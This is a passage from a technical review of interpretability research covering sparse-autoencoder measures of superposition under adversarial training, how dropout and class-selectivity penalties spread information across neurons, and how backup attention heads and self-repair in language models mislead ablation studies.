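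The last layer is a partial exception, because its weights contain one direction for each class. Stevinson and colleagues note that a ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 activations, so some of those directions must overlap. If they all have length 1, Shi and colleagues' bound implies that each direction's squared overlaps with the others sum to at least 488/512 ≈ 0.95 on average. But these directions represent only whole classes, not the fur, wheels and edges that earlier layers may represent.

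For everything else, researchers estimate the features with an SAE. Given a layer's activations x, it computes a longer list of feature strengths z and uses them to rebuild x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec z

Training minimises ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ|z_i|, where the second term pushes most of the strengths to zero. An SAE can have many more directions than the layer has neurons, so it can represent features in superposition. But researchers choose the number of directions in advance, so counting them doesn't measure how many features the layer represents. Two groups have derived other measures from SAEs, and their conclusions about adversarial training seem to conflict.

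### Reconstruction error in robust networks

Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18s that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet in 2020. One was standard, and the others had been trained to withstand image changes with a total length of up to 1, 3 or 5. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the output of each of the networks' four stages. For the main comparison, they used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest feature strengths and set the rest to zero. With k fixed at 8, 16 or 32, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

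Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as evidence of less superposition. With more superposition, an SAE has more features to learn, and more of them are active on a typical image. The features also overlap more, so the SAE must either falsely detect absent features or miss weak ones that are present. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change in the network that would lower the error.

A change in how neurons vary together could also change an SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose 100 neurons always rise and fall in step. They carry a single feature, and an SAE can reconstruct their activations with one direction. If the 100 neurons instead vary independently, they carry 100 features, and an SAE limited to eight active directions will make large errors. The errors differ greatly even though neither layer has any superposition. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations,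 which removes differences in average and spread but not in correlation. Robust networks also tend to be less accurate, and the activations of a network that distinguishes fewer things may be easier to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that untested confounds limit what we can infer from this error about the number of features or their interference.

The size of the SAEs is also somewhat uncertain. Gorton and Lewis gave them eight directions per dimension, but the stage widths they list, 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has stage widths of 64 to 512.

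In a second experiment, they counted how many SAE features were active on ordinary and attacked images. If attacks exploit interference, they should activate many features at once. The table shows averages over 100,000 images per condition, for an attack that takes one gradient step and for PGD.

| Part of the network | Ordinary images | Single-step attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
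| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images, as the interference account predicts. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference builds up from layer to layer and that a many-step attack exploits it better, which would explain why the single-step attack had almost no effect there. But if the SAE was trained only on ordinary images, it might need many directions to describe any unfamiliar activations, whether or not features interfere. Testing it on images that produce unusual activations for another reason, such as heavily blurred ones, would help separate the two explanations. The experiment compares two kinds of image, so it doesn't show whether robust networks have fewer features.

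### Effective features

Bereska and colleagues instead measure how evenly a layer's activation is spread over the SAE's features. They add up each feature's strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives the feature's share p_i. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, N. Ecologists use the formula for F to count the effective number of species in a habitat, where a species with few members should add little to the total.

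If four features have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.94, so F = e^0.94 ≈ 2.6. If the four shares are equal, the entropy is ln 4 and F is exactly 4. A layer with two neurons would have 1.3 effective features per neuron in the uneven case and 2 in the even one.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. The example shows that this can't be literally true, because four features at right angles need four neurons, even if three are rarely active. The formula doesn't include the angles between features, so F can rise from 2.6 to 4 without the network gaining a feature or changing a feature's direction. If F exceeds N, some of the SAE's directions must overlap, but a lower value doesn't rule out overlap. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks, not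 as a literal count.

The measure worked well for comparisons in toy models. One test used 100 networks that squeezed 20 features into five neurons. The measure was calculated both from the known weights and from SAEs trained only on the activations, and the two results had a correlation of 0.94. In another small network, the count levelled off as the SAE was enlarged, provided the penalty λ was at least 0.1. With λ = 0.01, the count kept growing because the SAE split single features into ever finer pieces.

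### When adversarial training adds features

If overlap makes networks vulnerable, as Elhage and colleagues proposed, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. Bereska and colleagues tested this on fully connected networks (MLPs), convolutional networks (CNNs) and ResNet-18. The MLPs and CNNs classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with between two and ten classes, and ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-10 images. The researchers trained each network normally and with PGD attacks of increasing strength, then fitted a separate SAE to every layer, with four directions per neuron and λ = 0.1.

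| Network or task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Small networks, three classes | More with weak attacks, fewer with strong ones |
| Small networks, ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| MLP with one hidden layer of 8 units | Fewer, whatever the number of classes |
| MLP with one hidden layer of 512 units | More, even with ten classes |
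| ResNet-18, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18, last two stages | Up to four times as many |

Adversarial training therefore does not always reduce the number of effective features. Bereska and colleagues attribute the direction of the change to how difficult the task is relative to the network's capacity. In their account, a network with spare capacity can add defensive features (the "abundance regime"), while one without it has to drop features to become robust (the "scarcity regime"). Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two small datasets, shifted the results towards fewer features, although the difference from MNIST was only just significant (p = 0.047).

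ResNet-18 gives the clearest evidence on capacity. When the researchers varied its width from a quarter of normal to double, wider networks gained more features, and the trend across the four widths was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. At a quarter of the normal width, the growth in late layers disappeared. The researchers suggest that early layers process simple patterns that small pixel changes can easily exploit, whereas late layers represent more meaningful properties and can safely represent more of them. The whole-network figures mostly reflect the late layers because the analysis weights each layer by its number of parameters, and the last stage holds about three quarters of a ResNet-18's parameters.

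Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for two results that don't fit the overall pattern. Some two-class MLPs had fewer features than three-class ones, and the largest reductions came in the first layer of MLPs but in the second layer of CNNs.

A higher number of effective features also need not mean more overlap. The results are ratios to the standard network, so a doubling could take a layer from 0.2 effective features per neuron to 0.4, and all of them could still be at right angles to each other. F cannot exceed the number of directions in the SAE, which is 4N here, so the ResNet-18 layers with the largest growth, where the count quadrupled, must have started with at most N effective features. By this measure, the standard network did not need superposition in those layers. The expansion therefore contradicts the prediction that robust networks always represent fewer features, but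 it is weaker evidence against the idea that overlap causes vulnerability.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Task difficulty could reconcile the two papers' results. Gorton and Lewis studied a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas the ResNet-18 that gained features in its late layers had to distinguish only ten. A small network with a hard task should be in the scarcity regime, where both teams expect fewer features. The toy models in which adversarial training reduced superposition also had little capacity relative to the number of features they had to store. However, Bereska and colleagues tested at most ten classes, so applying their trend to 1,000 is a large extrapolation.

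The measures could also disagree about the same network. Consider a layer with 512 neurons that stores 100 features, 40 of which are active on each image. Suppose that after adversarial training it stores 200 features, but only eight are active on each image. If the features are at right angles in both cases, neither version of the layer has any superposition. A TopK SAE with k = 8 could now reconstruct every image perfectly, where before it had to leave out most of the active features, so Gorton and Lewis's measure would indicate less superposition. If all features are used equally, the number of effective features would rise from 100 to 200, which indicates more superposition. The measures disagree because the error at a fixed k depends heavily on how many features are active at once, while the entropy depends on how many features are used over the whole dataset, and how evenly.

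The scale of a network's activations may also affect the feature count. Bereska and colleagues used the same penalty for every network and, unlike Gorton and Lewis, do not report standardising the activations. For a single feature of strength a along a direction of length 1, the SAE's loss is (a − z)² + λz, where z is the strength the SAE assigns to the feature and λ is the size of the penalty. This loss is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.05, so the SAE sets a feature of strength 0.04 to zero. If the network's activations were ten times larger, the same feature would have strength 0.4 and the SAE would record it at 0.35. A robust network could therefore seem to have more features because its activations are larger, or fewer because they are smaller.

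Researchers could test which explanation is right by applying both measures to the same pairs of networks, on tasks with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Shi and colleagues discuss both papers in their 2026 survey. They conclude that controlled examples link overlap to vulnerability, but that the importance of overlap in deep networks generally is unresolved.

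Both measures are also insensitive to the kind of change the toy models predict. In Elimadi's experiment, each of the 30 strong features made up about 3.1% of the total activation, compared with 0.1% for each of the 70 weak ones that adversarial training removed. Even with a perfect SAE, removing the weak features would lower the number of effective features only from about 41 to 30. Reconstruction error would hardly change either, because squaring makes the weak features count for even less. Elimadi names SAE tests on real networks as the next step, but those tests would need a way to detect weak features.

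### How reliable SAEs are

Several papers from 2026 cast doubt on whether SAEs find a network's real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 directions and the correct number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a layer fairly well without identifying most of the layer's features.

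Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs with nearly random directions score close to fully trained ones. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs with nearly random directions explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs. Their features scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90. Most of the reconstruction therefore came from combining many nearly random directions, which requires no knowledge of the network's features.

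The same control would be useful for Gorton and Lewis's result. If SAEs with nearly random directions also reconstructed the robust ResNet-18s' activations better than the standard one's, the lower error would reflect some general property of the activations, such as stronger correlations between neurons. If the difference appeared only with trained directions, the case for reduced superposition would be stronger. Korznikov and colleagues looked only briefly at an image model, CLIP. Some trained features showed clearer concepts than random ones, but many in the middle layers were ambiguous.

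Another problem is that SAEs trained on the same activations can find different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most features appeared in either almost all of the SAEs or almost none. The unstable features were active less often and contributed little to reconstruction. They differed individually between SAEs, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time.

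This is less of a problem for counting features than for identifying them. The reconstruction error and the number of effective features depend mostly on common, strong features, which tend to be stable, and Bereska and colleagues averaged over several SAEs in their validation experiments. But to find out which features a robust network has dropped, researchers would have to match features one by one, and an unstable feature could seem to disappear when only the SAE had changed. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a training method that makes SAEs with different starting points agree more closely. Bereska and colleagues propose training a single SAE on a standard and a robust network together, so that both networks share one list of features. This could also show whether the additional features in a robust network's late layers replace fragile ones or add to them.

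Neither group measured whether people understand the features of robust networks any better, and SAE scores are a poor substitute for measuring this. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared common SAE scores, including reconstruction quality and sparsity, on three image models. They also had a language model describe each feature from captions of image patches that activated it, then scored how well the description predicted the feature's activation on other patches. They checked this description-based score in a user study. The common scores did not correlate with the description-based score or with one another.

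A robust network's features could be easier to understand even where there are more of them. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may replace shortcuts people can't recognise with richer, recognisable features, or that the benefit may be limited to networks in the scarcity regime. Researchers could test both ideas with the click-and-describe tasks that Colin and colleagues used on vision transformers. They would need to apply the tasks to SAE features from matched standard and robust networks, including some that gained features and some that lost them.

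## Experiments that spread information across neurons

Some training methods change how a network divides information among its neurons. Dropout discourages the network from depending on any single neuron, and an extra term in the loss can encourage or discourage neurons that respond to only one class. Experiments with these methods test whether making a network more robust makes its individual neurons harder to interpret.

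### Removing units one after another

Morcos and colleagues removed units, by setting them to zero, from three kinds of network: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They trained some copies on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These copies lost accuracy faster than copies trained on the true labels as more units were removed. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained on true labels with varied settings, the area under the ablation curve, which plots accuracy against the number of units removed, had a correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy, so networks that do well on new images also tend to be robust to losing units.

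Removing the most class-selective units did not do the most damage to these networks. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.10. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.43, mostly because of the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Selective units in the ResNet-50 were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that explanations based on highly selective units may be misleading.

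They also compared CIFAR-10 networks with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread within each batch of training images. Networks with batch normalisation withstood the loss of units much better. Their units were less class-selective but carried more information about the class.

A less selective unit can provide more information about the class. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit that is fully active for every animal and inactive for every vehicle has a selectivity of only (1 − 5/9)/(1 + 5/9) ≈ 0.29 but provides 0.97 bits of information about the class. A unit that is active only for frogs has a selectivity of 1 but provides 0.47 bits.

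Dropout gave more limited protection. Morcos and colleagues trained digit networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Accuracy barely fell until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate used in training. Past that, networks trained on shuffled labels soon lost accuracy, while those trained on true labels were about equally robust whatever their dropout rate. This is probably because a network can survive dropout by copying information into other units, but gains nothing from making more copies than its dropout rate requires. Copying alone would leave each neuron with a single meaning, so these ablation curves don't show whether dropout makes neurons harder to interpret.

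### What one unit does for one class

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but removing a unit can lower accuracy on single classes much more than overall accuracy. Removing the bed unit from their AlexNet lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and 15 on "bedroom". Because each class is only one of 365, these two losses account for just (23 + 15)/365 ≈ 0.1 points of the overall loss of 0.2.

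Other units had effects like the bed unit's. Removing one of them lowered accuracy on one class by 50 points, and more than half of the units in the fifth and last convolutional layer each lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points when removed. Removing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had almost no effect.

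Removing a more selective unit also did more damage to the class that unit affected most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from how well a unit matched each of their 1,198 labelled concepts. It picked the right class out of 365 38.7% of the time. The concept a unit matches is therefore a real but imperfect clue to what the unit does for the network.

They then added 50% dropout to the fifth layer of the network, which already used dropout in two later layers. This lowered accuracy by 2% and spread class information across the layer, so removing any one unit did much less damage to the class most affected by its removal.

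That result alone doesn't mean that the units became harder to interpret, since dropout trains a network to work with units removed. The number of units that matched a labelled concept also fell greatly, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on ablation. However, Zhou and colleagues counted these units only in the fifth layer, and units in the fourth layer became more important to particular classes, apparently to compensate. The drop may therefore be smaller across the whole network.

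Batch normalisation also reduced the class information in single units, in this case across all the convolutional layers and with little change in accuracy.

Dropout does not have this effect in every network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports that neurons became clearer and more class-specific with dropout, although ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 changed little. One possible reason for the disagreement, suggested by the copying argument, is that a layer with spare neurons can protect its features by copying them, whereas a crowded layer has to mix them. Neither paper tests this explanation, and their networks and scores also differ.

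### Training for or against class selectivity

Dropout changes many things in a network besides the selectivity of its units. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity directly by training networks to minimise

classification loss − α × (average class selectivity).

They averaged selectivity over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer. A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them.

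An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12, but accuracy was no worse than in the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and with α = 5 the ResNet-18 classified about 25% of images correctly.

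Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, then tested such networks on corrupted and attacked images. Lowering selectivity raised the ResNet-18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images by as much as 4%. In a longer version of the work, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), accuracy rose from 13.5% to 17% at α = −2 and improved on all 15 types of corruption. A ResNet-50 improved on 14 of the 15, and on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 improved on 14 of 19 types.

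Higher clean accuracy explains only part of this. If clean accuracy was the same as in *Selectivity considered harmful*, the ordinary ResNet-18 kept about 26% of it on corrupted images (13.5/51.6), and the less selective one kept at least about 32% (17/53.6). Leavitt and Morcos made a similar adjustment and found that the benefit of lower selectivity remained.

Vulnerability to attacks, by contrast, fell as selectivity rose. When attacks were weak, the lower clean accuracy of highly selective networks outweighed their robustness, but their advantage became clear as attacks grew stronger. The papers plot these results as curves without stating the accuracies.

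The attacks may have been weak. The longer paper allowed PGD to change each pixel by up to 16/255 but used steps of only 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, reaching that limit takes more than 600 steps. The 40 steps that the paper used to analyse activations can change a pixel by at most 0.004, or about 1/255.

To check whether uninformative gradients were protecting the selective networks, Leavitt and Morcos designed attacks using ordinary networks and tried them on the others. The selective networks still did better against strong attacks, so the direction of the effect seems real, but its size against a modern test such as AutoAttack is unknown.

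The relationship also held in reverse. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of altered images to make it more robust, lowered selectivity slightly, about as much as α = −0.1 or −0.2 did. Adversarial training with PGD raised selectivity, and stronger attacks raised it further. But it also left more units permanently inactive, and the trend was clear only after Leavitt and Morcos removed these units from the average.

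Spreading information over many units may protect against noise but not against attacks, because independent noise mostly cancels out while an attacker's pushes in the same direction add up. The same is true of averaging the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

This explains the missing protection but not the greater vulnerability. About the vulnerability, Leavitt and Morcos also observed that a small change to the input changed the output more in less selective networks. The sensitivity of units in these networks also varied less from unit to unit and from image to image, so an attacker could reliably change many of them at once.

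### Is class selectivity a good measure of interpretability?

If class selectivity measures interpretability, these experiments show that interpretability conflicts with corruption robustness but benefits adversarial robustness. But the animal detector described above has a selectivity of only 0.29, although anyone could understand it. A unit could also score 1 by responding to a single class because of a faint pattern that nobody can see. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general.

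A network that Leavitt and Morcos penalised for class selectivity might therefore have replaced its frog detectors with equally understandable detectors of legs or fur. They did rule out a simpler possibility, that the network kept its class-selective directions but rotated them away from the neuron axes. For each layer, they searched for the weighted sums of units that were most class-selective. Even these became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. This search could not detect features that several classes share, such as legs or fur.

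Zhou and colleagues avoid much of the problem with class selectivity because their 1,198 concepts include objects, parts and textures that occur in many classes. In their experiment, dropout reduced both class-specific information and the number of units that matched a concept. This result is better evidence of a conflict between robustness and interpretability than a fall in class selectivity alone, but it concerns robustness to lost units, not to corrupted images.

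Nobody appears to have tested whether people find units easier to understand in networks trained for high or low class selectivity. The automated score that Zimmermann and colleagues applied to 835 models could provide a first answer with little effort. Without such a test, the results show that corruption robustness conflicts with class selectivity in small image classifiers, but they show a conflict with interpretability only if we assume that class-selective units are easier to understand.

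Understanding a unit is also different from understanding the network. Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers too often use a neuron's properties to explain a network without checking that the network depends on them. A ResNet-20 can perform nearly as well with almost no class-selective units, so class selectivity is not necessary for good performance. But Zhou and colleagues found by ablating units that when a network does have selective units, its accuracy on particular classes can depend heavily on them.

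### Fewer features in less readable neurons

If dropout forces a network to store features redundantly, it should leave room for fewer features. Bereska and colleagues tested this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* with small networks that solved three parity tasks at once. In each task, the network had to tell whether four particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks had one hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 90%.

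As the rate increased, the number of effective features, estimated with an SAE, fell steadily by up to 50%. The drop was sharpest in narrow networks. This fits the idea that copies take up space that other features could use. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, the least important features get no capacity when a network runs short of it.

A layer can therefore have fewer features even though its neurons are harder to interpret. In the four-neuron example at the start, spreading two features over all the neurons protects both features but makes every neuron respond to both. If the network uses its features equally, the layer has two effective features, compared with four when each neuron stores its own. The spread-out layer would be more confusing to someone examining its neurons one by one, but an SAE would have half as many directions to find.

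The evidence for this account is indirect. Bereska and colleagues did not measure how interpretable the neurons were, and Zhou and colleagues did not count the features in their AlexNet. Accuracy on the parity tasks also fell as dropout increased, and a network that performs worse may need fewer features for that reason alone. Bereska and colleagues describe the finding as preliminary.

Marshall and Kirchner provide some support from networks that compress and reconstruct images. With more dropout, the variation in a layer's activations was concentrated in fewer directions, which is a sign of redundancy. Projections of the activations onto random directions also explained more of the variation in the input when dropout was higher. Redundancy may thus make a whole layer easier to decode even as it makes single neurons harder to interpret, although people still have to make sense of what they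 decode.

In Leavitt and Morcos's networks, penalising class selectivity made activations in early layers vary along more directions rather than fewer. Dropout and a selectivity penalty can both make neurons less specific to a class, but they don't seem to reorganise a layer in the same way. A result about one, such as the gain in corruption robustness, may therefore not apply to the other.

### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

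Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that this can happen even when a network has more than enough neurons to give every feature its own. The random weights at the start of training may link two features to the same neuron more strongly than to any other, and training then strengthens both links. Either a penalty that keeps activations sparse or noise inside the network can cause this strengthening.

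Such coincidences are common even in wide layers. Suppose each of 100 features starts out strongest in a randomly chosen one of 1,000 neurons. There are 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so we should expect about five pairs to share one, even with ten neurons for every feature. The layer would need about 5,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one.

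Sharing a neuron does little harm if the two features rarely occur together, because the rest of the input usually shows which one is present. If they often occur together, training is more likely to separate them. It is therefore an open question how many polysemantic neurons in large networks arise this way. Shi and colleagues note that the theory covers simplified settings, but Lecomte and colleagues also observed the effect in trained models.

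This makes dropout experiments harder to interpret. Dropout is a kind of noise, so it might produce polysemantic neurons by preserving accidental overlaps as well as by encouraging redundancy. Only redundancy would protect the network against losing units. If many polysemantic neurons are accidents, a better initialization or training method might remove them without making the network less robust. Lecomte and colleagues call for research into how much performance a network would lose by avoiding polysemantic neurons.

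### Dropout in language models

Dropout matters less for current language models than for the image networks of 2018. It helps prevent a network from memorising its training data, which is less of a danger when a model sees each text only once. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compares models trained with dropout throughout, with dropout only early in training, and with none. The models trained without dropout performed best on every measure. The paper also notes that there is no reported use of dropout in recent open models such as LLaMA.

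Models trained without dropout were also easier to edit, both with MEND, which changes a model's weights, and with ReFT, which changes its internal activations. A fact stored in one place should be easier to change than one stored in several, so this result fits the idea that dropout spreads information across neurons. But ease of editing is only indirect evidence about interpretability, since an edit can work without anyone understanding the mechanism it changes.

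Leaving out dropout improved these models' performance and probably made information less scattered, so there was no reason to accept less readable neurons in exchange for accuracy. Single neurons in language models may also be more useful than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, describe its computations as sparsely as SAE features do. About 100 of these neurons were enough to control whether the model made verbs agree with their subjects.

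However, training without dropout does not remove redundancy. *Polysemantic Dropout* measures how many of the most active neurons in a medical language model can be switched off before its answer changes. It uses this number to recognise questions outside the model's specialty, on the assumption that the model stores familiar material more redundantly. This method outperformed the simpler ones tested.

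## How backup components mislead ablation and attribution

Ablating a component may do no damage if another can do the same job, and the test then suggests that neither one matters.

Suppose components A and B can each supply 4 units of output, and the network uses the larger of the two amounts. The output is 4. It stays at 4 if we remove either one, but drops to 0 if we remove both. Ablating one component at a time therefore gives A and B a score of 0 each, the same as a component with no connection to the output.

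Gradients don't reveal the redundancy either. Suppose A supplies 4.1, B supplies 4, and the output is the larger of the two. A small change to A changes the output by the same amount, while a small change to B has no effect. A common estimate of importance multiplies each component's gradient by its activation, which gives A 4.1 and B 0. But removing A would lower the output by only 0.1, because B would take over. The estimate misses this because a gradient measures the effect of very small changes, and B affects the output only after a larger one.

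The Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing up a joint result, averages a component's effect over every possible order of removal. When A and B can each supply the full output of 4, removing the first leaves the output unchanged, and removing the second lowers it by 4. Each component is first in one order and second in the other, so each gets (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and the shares add up to the whole output. But two components that each add 2 to a plain sum would also get 2 each, so the Shapley value shows that A and B matter, but not that either can replace the other. To see that, we have to compare the loss from removing both, which is 4, with the losses from removing each alone, which add up to 0.

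### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, encountered this problem in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. They studied how it completes sentences that name two people and stop just as one gives something to the other. For example, the right continuation of "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" is "Mary". On average, the model's logit (its raw score for a possible next token) was 3.56 higher for the right name than for the wrong one.

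They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the network's 144 attention heads. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another. Three of the 26, the name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence, where the network makes its prediction. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the name movers with averages from similar sentences, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated, and the researchers called the eight most influential backup name movers. Four of the eight already behaved much like name movers in the intact network. Two copied both names equally, and the other two mainly copied the wrong name.

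Faithfulness, the usual test of a circuit, does not reveal missing backups. The 26-head circuit reproduced 87% of the intact network's logit difference of 3.56. A simpler circuit came closer, within 0.1 of the full difference, even though it left out two heads that push against the right name and the backup heads that keep the behaviour going after damage.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of whether the circuit was complete, meaning that it should still behave like the full network when the same heads are removed from both. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tested only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads revealed little difference between the circuit and the network. But a search that picked heads one by one to make the difference as large as possible found subsets where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit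 was incomplete even with the backups included.

They suggested that training with dropout had produced the backups.

### Self-repair without dropout

Backup behaviour can develop without dropout. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found behaviour similar to GPT-2 Small's in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without any form of dropout. Dropout may still have encouraged backups in GPT-2 Small.

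Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total, and the model computes the logits from the final total. Researchers can therefore calculate a layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds to a logit while everything else stays fixed. Later layers may also build on that output, so removing the layer should lower the logit by at least its direct effect. On 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer usually lowered the logit by less than that.

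Later layers compensated for the loss. When one attention layer was removed, a later one often raised the answer's logit more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the direct effect to the compensation explained 92% of the variation.

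At that layer, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the logit less, which does not require a backup. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. An ablation study would count the 0.7 difference as self-repair, even though the network has no second component that does the head's job.

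Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text instead of one chosen task. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicted the damage from ablation. On some tokens, removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

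Part of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the size before the removal and S′ the size after it, and no later component reacts, the logit changes by

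(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

If the logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that LayerNorm accounts for about 30% of self-repair. Setting a head's output to zero changes the size of the total more than other ablation methods do, so apparent repair depends partly on the method researchers use.

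A few neurons that push down less after the ablation account for another part of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But different neurons repair on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

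Rushing and Nanda think circuit researchers can often cope with partial repair, because they mainly need to know which components matter. A few matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after the network has made up for some of the damage. This helps less when repair is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers.

### Measuring again after a removal

Some backups are impossible to find by examining each component of the intact network separately, as Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved with a small example. Let q be 1 while the primary component is present and 0 after its removal, and let b be the backup's activation. The output is

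q + (1 − q)·b.

In the intact network q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever b is. The backup therefore has a gradient of zero, and ablating it has no effect. The same is true of a component that does not appear in the formula. If the two also have the same activation, no score based only on gradient, ablation effect and activation can be used to distinguish them. After the removal, q is 0 and the output equals b. Ablating the backup now destroys the output, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

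Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, measures each component's ablation effect before and after removing the primary components, then ranks components by how much the effect grew. In the opening example, the effect grows by 4 − 0 = 4 for B and by 0 for the unconnected C.

They tested the method on the name movers in GPT-2 Small. Setting the outputs of all three to zero lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 on their prompts. They then ranked the other 141 heads to see whether the eight known backups ranked highest. The score below is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. A forward pass computes the network's output and a backward pass computes gradients. The pass counts exclude the initial run of the intact network.

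| Basis of the ranking | Forward passes | Backward passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact network | 141 | 0 | 0.603 |
| Gradient times activation in the intact network | 1 | 1 | 0.650 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 142 | 0 | 0.758 |
| Growth in gradient times activation | 2 | 2 | 0.911 |
| Growth in ablation effect | 283 | 0 | 0.941 |

Gradients recover most of the backups' signal when researchers compute them both before and after the removal. The ordinary gradient method therefore fails mainly because it uses only one state of the network.

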